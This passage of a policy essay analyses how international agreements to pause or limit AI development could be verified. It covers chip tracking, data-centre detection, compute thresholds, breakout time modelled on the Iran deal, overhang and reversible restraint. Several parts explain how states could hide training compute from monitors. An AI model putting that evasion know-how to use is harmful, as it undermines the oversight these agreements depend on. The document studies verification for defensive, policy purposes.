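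They also find that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. Perfect monitoring would reveal cheating at once, so the watcher would be no worse off than if it had never made a deal. But the model assumes that one period of secret work achieves little, and a sudden advance in AI would break that assumption.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how the access needed to verify disarmament can also endanger the government being inspected. American intelligence could not check Iraq's disarmament from outside, and important parts of its weapons programmes came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the office guarded his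 life, so inspections there could have helped the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. Almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which Iraq no longer had.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is probably too strong, because Iraq also doubted that compliance would end the sanctions, and it planned to restart its programmes if the sanctions ended.

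Narrower inspections can detect violations while exposing fewer secrets. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces covered missiles on mobile launchers, so satellites could not count them reliably. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was banned but did not reveal the design of permitted ones.

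### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

The chips are the easiest part to follow, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore suggests that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards.

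Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It traced just 15 percent to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites.

Large data centres are detectable by their power use and cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

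| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatt | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are very little evidence about small data centres, and intelligence agencies may do better than one public experiment. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule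 out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady 10 megawatts or more, so high power use does not prove that a site is used for AI.

Other parts of an AI programme have no such outward signs. A few researchers may find a better training method through small experiments. A state can also split a training run among many small sites. Even at a known data centre, training can look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, and those attempts require much the same computation as answering customers.

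Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. It adds that the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. It cites the 1987 missile treaty as proof that verification can work, but notes that such verification systems took decades to build. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) objects that the company's analysis never mentions China, without which a global pause is impossible.

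The comparison with silos is fair for small and medium training runs but less convincing for the largest ones, which need sites that satellites can find.

### The limits in two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, has drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations performed by chips). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

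These limits are a cautious judgment, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The ban begins slightly below the amount of training used for some well-known models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with a fixed ban, one starting at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷.

A limit on operations restricts the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so a small site can break it by running longer. The table shows how long hidden chips would need to exceed the limit, assuming they run at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed.

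| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month, and a satellite would probably miss the site. The agreement therefore depends on finding chips before anyone can hide them, and it requires owners to register any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit.

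A cheat could still link thousands of unregistered clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates this and adds a second registration limit, on memory. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cheat's costs and require five times as many sites. Technicians would have to maintain tens of thousands of sites, and at least one of them would probably reveal the operation. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to a scale nobody has tried.

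Plan A is a proposal by forecasters at the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese control of AI. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would show where the rest are.

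This forecast assumes that governments have full access to company records. Epoch AI, working without that access, traced 78 percent of chips to an owner. Even the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips. If one state hid a tenth of those, and each was as fast as an H100, the hidden chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months.

### When better methods need less compute

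A compute limit works only as long as dangerous models need more compute than it allows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability.

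A ban that started at 10²⁷ FLOPs would have allowed all of those models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. He said that since June the company had recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ is one-hundredth of 10²⁶, so Kaplan's figures alone do not show that MIRI's limit is too high.

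The disclosure also doesn't establish how much compute the most capable models used. The opening post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news bad for agreements based on compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models used more than 10²⁶.

Better methods would eventually undermine the lower limit too. If they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁴ after 6.6 years. The same drop would take 4.2 years if the compute needed fell to a third each year, and 2.6 years if it fell to a sixth. After that drop, 100 chips in a container could do in ten months what once took 10,000 chips in a data centre that a satellite could find.

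The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Progress at the frontier may therefore be faster than 1.9-fold a year, and small hidden runs may benefit less from it.

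Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover more legitimate users and smaller sites. Scher and colleagues accept that better algorithms weaken their limits, so their draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. It would enforce that ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, but research is the part of an AI programme that outsiders can observe least.

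Another option is to limit the compute available for research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, cutting research compute by 90 percent while labour stays the same would slow progress by about 65 percent. The cut would also slow the erosion of any limit on training.

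Inspectors would have to tell research from other work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of every computation and let auditors check the logs. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That would be 60,000 chips in a fleet of a million.

Governments could instead limit what models can do. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This loss falls with better algorithms as well as more compute, but it doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

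Satellites cannot measure a model's loss, so a foreign inspector would need access to the model or its training records, which are among the things a rival would most like to steal. This makes the transparency–security trade-off much worse than it is for counting chips. The two governments would need a device like the sensor at the missile factory that reported only whether a model had crossed the limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology that Plan A requires inside data centres should take one or two years to develop.

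## Breakout time: how long AI restraint stays safe

Even perfect monitoring helps little if it detects a violation only after the rival has won. The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran therefore planned around breakout time, the time a state needs to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning restraint. For Iran, that capability was enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) puts Iran's breakout time before the negotiations at two to three months. American negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

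### How the Iran deal arrived at one year

Analysts measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. The Washington Institute estimates that turning natural uranium into one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material takes about 5,000 units. Each of Iran's oldest centrifuges, the IR-1s, did between 0.75 and 1 unit of work a year. At 1 unit each, the 9,000 machines Iran was running before the deal would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or 6.7 months. Iran could have gone faster because it had another 9,000 idle machines and a large stock of partly enriched uranium.

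The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s, which by the same arithmetic would need 11.9 months. It also let Iran keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which would shorten that time, while machines that did less than 1 unit a year would lengthen it. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* reports that the US government estimated 12 months. The limits could also offset each other, as Defense One explains, so negotiators could have allowed Iran more uranium and fewer centrifuges and still kept the breakout time at a year.

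The one-year figure covered only part of the problem. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that once Iran had enough uranium for a bomb, building the weapon would take several more months. It also notes that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret sites than declared ones. Before the deal, FPRI (2015), an American think tank, objected that the inspections under discussion could not rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges.

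The one-year breakout time also lasted only as long as the limits did. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by late February 2020.

### Detection and response both take time

The rule behind the Iranian standard applies to any agreement. The time needed to detect a violation and respond to it must be shorter than the breakout time. Suppose a breakout takes 12 months, intelligence agencies need seven months to notice it, and governments need three more to agree on a response and carry it out. They have two months to spare. If the breakout time falls to nine months, they will be a month too late, even if they are certain to detect the violation.

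The timing of detection also affects how far it lowers the trust threshold. In the earlier illustration where exploitation is decisive, the threshold was 0.92, with a mutual race worth 2 and being exploited worth −10. If the restrained state has an 80 percent chance of detecting a breakout early enough to get back to the mutual race, misplaced trust is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.4 on average. The state then loses 2.4 by trusting wrongly and 1 by being needlessly hostile, so the threshold falls to 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. If half of those detections come too late, the threshold is 0.88, only slightly below the 0.92 without monitoring.

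### How long a leader can stop

For AI, the breakout time depends partly on how far the rival is behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower and calculates the follower's catch-up time, which is how long it needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. The catch-up time in months is

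ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose δ is 0.132 and u is 3.9. At first, the follower closes about 17 percent of the original gap a month, 13 points through diffusion and 3.4 through its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months, so the leader is six months ahead in the usual sense. But the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. When half the gap remains, it closes only 10 percent of the original gap a month, and near the end only 3.4 percent. Catching up therefore takes ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months.

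Gan assumed that a six-month lead gives the leader a year. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan worked backwards from them to find that diffusion would have to account for about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share. If it were zero, and the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, a six-month lead would give the leader six months.

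In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows, and the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead for longer if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. This takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, because the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. But a leader that moved this slowly would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

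Gan also estimates how much a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe, assuming that a leader developing alone at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing one. If both states race, the risk is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. On these estimates, the main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures also assume that the first state to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If it cannot, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

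In this model, some domestic safety rules increase the global risk when the follower keeps racing. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader most when its systems are most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. Slowing the follower works better. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at the leading laboratories, adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, adds 1.5 months.

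### Why the time shrinks during a pause

In a joint pause, both states stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which grows more slowly because of diminishing returns, doubles every year. A follower that breaks out later in the pause starts from the same point with more compute, so the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

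A standard that is safe at the start can therefore become unsafe without either side breaking a rule. Detecting a breakout within ten months is good enough on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

The trust threshold rises too. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the earlier illustration, the leader can restart immediately, and a breakout is equally likely to be detected in any month, with detection taking six months on average. The threshold is then 0.62 when the catch-up time is 12 months, 0.74 when it is 8.61 months, and 0.82 when it is 5.74 months. A government that was 75 percent sure its rival would comply should join at the start but want to leave before the end of the second year, even if it had learned nothing bad about the rival.

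### How much monitoring the parties will pay for

More monitoring can make up for a shorter catch-up time if the parties are willing to pay for it. Gan's main example gives each state a payoff of 2.5 from joint restraint, 3.2 from a breakout that the rival does not answer in time, 1.0 from a mutual race and 0.6 from waiting while the rival advances. Joint restraint is therefore worth 1.5 more than a mutual race, with 0.9 of that coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development spending.

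Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a breakout in progress. Let w be the response window, the time in which a restrained state can still detect and answer the breakout. Gan calculates it as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The chance that a breakout goes undetected throughout the window is e^(−mw). A state that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time and 1.0 if somebody does, so it prefers to comply when

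2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or mw ≥ 0.383, so deterrence requires at least 0.383/w findings a month. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.032 findings a month, which means monitoring can take an average of up to about 31 months to discover a breakout and still deter it.

Monitoring costs each state 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Since a state gains only 1.5 from cooperating, it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. The window must then be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart at once, the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, no level of monitoring is both enough to deter a breakout and worth its cost.

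| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from restraint after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement stays safe only until month 10.9, which is eight months earlier. It also loses eight months if the rival can double its compute every three months instead of six.

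The parties can also gain time by making restraint more valuable. If both commit to the same safety research and can verify it, Gan estimates that the agreement lasts through month 25.5. The research lowers the risk of catastrophe only for states that comply, so it makes a breakout less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile.

In this model, monitoring can deter a breakout that would still probably succeed. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a state holds back only because the 32 percent chance of failure makes the gamble unattractive. Even with the most monitoring the parties would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate they would pay for. The agreement would therefore not adequately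 protect a government against a rival it has misjudged or a reckless leader who ignores the odds.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

Gan's follower is weak. The leader could match its research with 1.7 percent of its own compute, and the follower relies on diffusion for the rest of its progress. Restraint would stay safe for much less time against a stronger follower.

| Follower, six months behind at the start | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
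|---|---|---|
| 81% of its progress comes from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None from diffusion, compute equal to the leader's | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the first. An agreement with the last-row follower becomes possible only if monitoring is cheaper. At half the price, the critical window is 3.45 months, less than 4.4.

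If the two states are exactly level, whichever breaks out is ahead immediately, so the useful measure is how large a lead must be to be decisive, rather than catch-up time. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement is possible at Gan's baseline price. If the lead must be 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it must be 18, until month 22.8.

Equally matched states may agree more easily on equal limits, but neither has a lead that would protect it while it works out whether the other is cheating. Parity may therefore help arms control less than people usually hope.

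### What the dates depend on

Gan presents 18.9 months as an illustration, not a forecast. The example assigns values to survival and strategic control without evidence. The monitoring cost of 27 is also invented, and it covers only resources. It excludes the secrets a state exposes to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The model also assumes that every monitoring finding is true and public, so no state restarts because of a false alarm.

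Another assumption in the model is that being overtaken is decisive, but the equations suggest otherwise. Suppose the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but then it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own slow research. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The breakout is a disaster for the leader only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm before then.

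Both of Gan's states are greedy, meaning that they would rather exploit a restrained rival than join it in restraint (3.2 against 2.5), and each knows this about the other. The model therefore shows how monitoring could restrain two states that have no trust in each other. It does not cover a security seeker that is unsure of its rival's intentions. Such a state cares about how often monitoring would protect it, and in the earlier illustration a 32 percent chance of timely detection would lower its trust threshold only from 0.92 to 0.89.

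The threat to restart may be the weakest part of the agreement. Deterrence works only if the rival believes that the leader would respond to a breakout by racing, and racing is dangerous. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent when both states advance and 20 percent when one does, and a leader that discovers a breakout still prefers to race. In Gan's own scenario, however, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the rival advance alone, and the rival knows it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

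A lower risk of catastrophe does not solve the problem. If full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the leader is willing to restart from the first day. But cooperation is then worth so little that the states will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, about three days in.

### Overhang

Gan's time limit on safe restraint exists because compute accumulates while nobody is allowed to use it to build stronger models. This unused capacity is usually called overhang, and it allows a sudden jump in capability once restraint ends. It can be chips or known techniques that people are not allowed to use.

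A pause does not always create a dangerous overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that rapid progress follows only if someone evades the limits or suddenly lifts them, and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without the pause. They are unlikely to catch up fully, because they learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. A pause also deprives them of revenue and of better AI tools for their research. Governments can make a sudden lifting less likely by raising a limit gradually instead of letting it expire on a set date.

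Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the worry to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would stop most software progress from about 2030 while compute kept growing, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The fear is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. The planners themselves estimate that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

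These figures depend heavily on how much compute speeds up research. Under Gan's assumption, 100 times as much compute makes research only ten times as fast, so the year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033, which is still far too short for inspectors who need months.

Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could adopt all the banned algorithms at once, which would add to the danger. Gan's model omits this possibility, so it may overstate how long a leader has. Plan A would also bring China close to the United States in compute and give both countries the same algorithms, and the response window is shortest when rivals are nearly equal.

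Plan A would slow compute growth after 2033 to about a third of the rate Gan assumes, which works in its favour. At that rate, Gan's 18.9 months would become a little under five years, about as long as the full pause proposed in Plan A between 2035 and 2040. But this applies only if the follower is as weak as the one Gan assumes.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least to begin with. Governments would freeze the construction of chip plants and data centres and let software improve slowly, so that less unused capacity builds up. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and progress through better software may produce systems whose reasoning people cannot read. How much the overhang matters also depends on what would happen without a deal. A faster explosion after a failed deal makes things only slightly worse if an unrestrained race would almost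 certainly have ended in catastrophe, but the deal could create a new danger if the race would probably have been slow and survivable. Plan A's safeguard is each country's ability to destroy the other's compute.

### How much time there is now

A proposal that circulated shortly before the summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026 would adapt the Iranian standard to AI. It would permit only models that a well-equipped team would need an estimated two to three years to develop into gravely dangerous AI, such as a system that can improve itself without human help. AI progress is much harder to predict than uranium enrichment, so the extra time is meant to leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. As with Iran, governments could trade one limit against another, by permitting a stronger model but fewer chips.

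The proposal's author also believed that self-improving AI was only one or two years away. If so, freezing AI at its present level would already be too late to meet the target. Governments would have to delete the strongest models or severely cut the supply of chips. Deleting models has limited effect, because anyone can keep a copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

The best of these open models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the general lag at about 4.4 months, based on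 the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Both figures compare publicly available models, so they measure the American lead over China only indirectly. Companies in either country may have stronger private models. But if the lead were 93 days and gave a leader that stopped twice that long, as in Gan's main case, the leader would have about six months. That is less than the critical window of 6.89 months, so under Gan's assumptions an agreement could not start. The actual time could be even shorter, because a follower that is closer behind has less left to copy and depends more on its own research.

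Breakout time also depends on how fast a state could move once it resumed development, and that speed may have changed in 2026. In November, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, accepting that this would show competitors where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

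The new rate shortens breakout time under any limit that uses this measure. Suppose an agreement froze models at a loss 0.05 above the level that governments considered dangerous. A state that broke out would need less than four months to reach that level, compared with about two years and three months at the old rate.

The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had. If so, the jump was a one-off and is weak evidence about the future trend. It would also be a small, real example of an overhang, which a company released in five or six months while under no treaty and with nothing to hide from inspectors.

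## Making AI restraint reversible

A government that doubts its rival's intentions will want to be able to undo its restraint if the agreement fails. Reversibility can mean that the government can take back its own concession, or that the balance of power can return to what it was before the agreement. A government that has paused a training run can restart it within days, but this does not recover the lead it lost while its rival kept training.

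### What a state can take back

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sorts developments that could make AI harder to restrain by how difficult they are to undo. Barnett classes a government's refusal of inspections as reversible, because the government can change its mind. Chips are difficult to find again once they have spread to many owners. Better algorithms and dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse.

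A government that deletes every copy of a dangerous model cannot prove to its rival that it has done so. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy is easy to hide. Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A greedy state could therefore announce that it had deleted its model and keep a copy.

| Concession | Can the state take it back? | Would that restore the earlier balance? |
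|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Yes, quickly | Only if the rival paused too and neither side gained much compute |
| Postponing data centres | Yes, but construction takes time | Only if the rival also postponed its own |
| Admitting inspectors | Yes, by expelling them | Not fully, because they remember what they saw |
| Exporting chips | No, but it can stop further sales | No, as long as the chips remain useful |
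| Publishing methods or model weights | No | No |

### Why an easily reversed concession reveals little

The safest concessions for a security seeker are also easy for a greedy state to fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of a pause lowers a security seeker's payoff by 0.25 and a greedy state's by 0.5, and that winning the rival's trust is again worth 2 to the security seeker and 3 to the greedy state. The greedy state will imitate any pause shorter than six months, while the security seeker will accept up to eight. Agreeing to a binding seven-month pause would therefore distinguish a security seeker from a greedy state, but agreeing to a pause that either side could end after a month would not. However, a greedy rival could exploit the binding pause for all seven months.

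States can reduce this conflict by making restraint hard to abandon at will but easy to abandon if the rival cheats. A greedy state wants to be free to restart whenever it sees an opportunity, whereas a security seeker mainly needs to be able to restart if its rival does. This approach resembles the tying of hands that *Demonstrating Restraint* analyses. It works only if states can establish that a breach has occurred and respond fast enough to matter.

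### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for reversible restraint is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It takes the form of a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained its four principles:

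- **Buy time.** Governments ban intelligence explosions.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train models and what their research data centres are doing, but customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so no single project has an overwhelming lead.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres they built under it.

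The two governments would make the deal around 2029. In the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a ceiling that the governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI was as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to study how to make stronger systems safe. If that work succeeded, superintelligence would follow in about 2040, and if it didn't, the pause could continue.

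The planners do not want to wait much longer than that because they expect the deal to fail eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites as precedents New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Secret projects are another reason to hurry, since the planners estimate that a state using only hidden chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

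Reversibility matters because available compute keeps growing while the deal lasts. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before.

Kokotajlo proposes two ways to destroy the new compute. New American chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The United States would also put its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would put its own in Canada. The owners would probably destroy their chips before letting a rival take them. He thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centres outside Washington. He recommends using both methods, since somebody might find a way around the codes.

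The choice of host countries is open to negotiation. TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada as an easy target for the United States. Kokotajlo expects some country would agree in return for money and influence over AI. He estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt something like Plan A, and about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

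### What each side would hold after a collapse

Each country would keep some compute in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, to match what it had before the deal. Forethought gives the shares each would hold. The table sets the world's compute before the deal at 100, applies Forethought's estimate that it would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040, and assumes that the reserves are as large as the original stocks.

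| | United States | China | Rest of the world | Who knows the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 12 | Mainly American companies |
| In 2040, with the deal intact | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 | Everyone |
| After a collapse, if all sides destroy the new compute | 80 | 8 | 12 | Everyone |
| After a collapse, if nobody does | 350,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 | Everyone |

Destroying the chips would restore the earlier balance of compute but not of knowledge. China would again have a tenth of America's compute, but it would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology. A state that had cheated might also have made discoveries of its own. Kokotajlo accepts that nobody can "uninvent algorithms", which is one reason he would let compute grow while holding back software, since a rival can at least destroy compute.

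Mutual destruction would also increase the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 1.75 under the deal to ten. China would therefore have less reason to respond to an American breach, and a greedy American government might welcome mutual destruction. The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite danger, that China might start the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips, because the United States would lose more. The post adds that an unstable leader might start it for no good reason.

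TheZvi quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as arguing that a button that stops everyone's compute concentrates power less than one whose owner can exempt itself. But Plan A's destruction of compute is mutual only if both sides can carry it out. A state that had secretly disabled the switches on its own chips and placed troops to defend its data centres could destroy its rival's compute and keep its own.

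### Would a state destroy its rival's chips?

Forethought doubts most of all that a government would punish a breach. Fear of retaliation discourages the attacker in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it would discourage the state that has to enforce the deal, because that state would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the cheater's. The destruction would also have to include chip plants and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly. By then, these might make up most of the physical economy.

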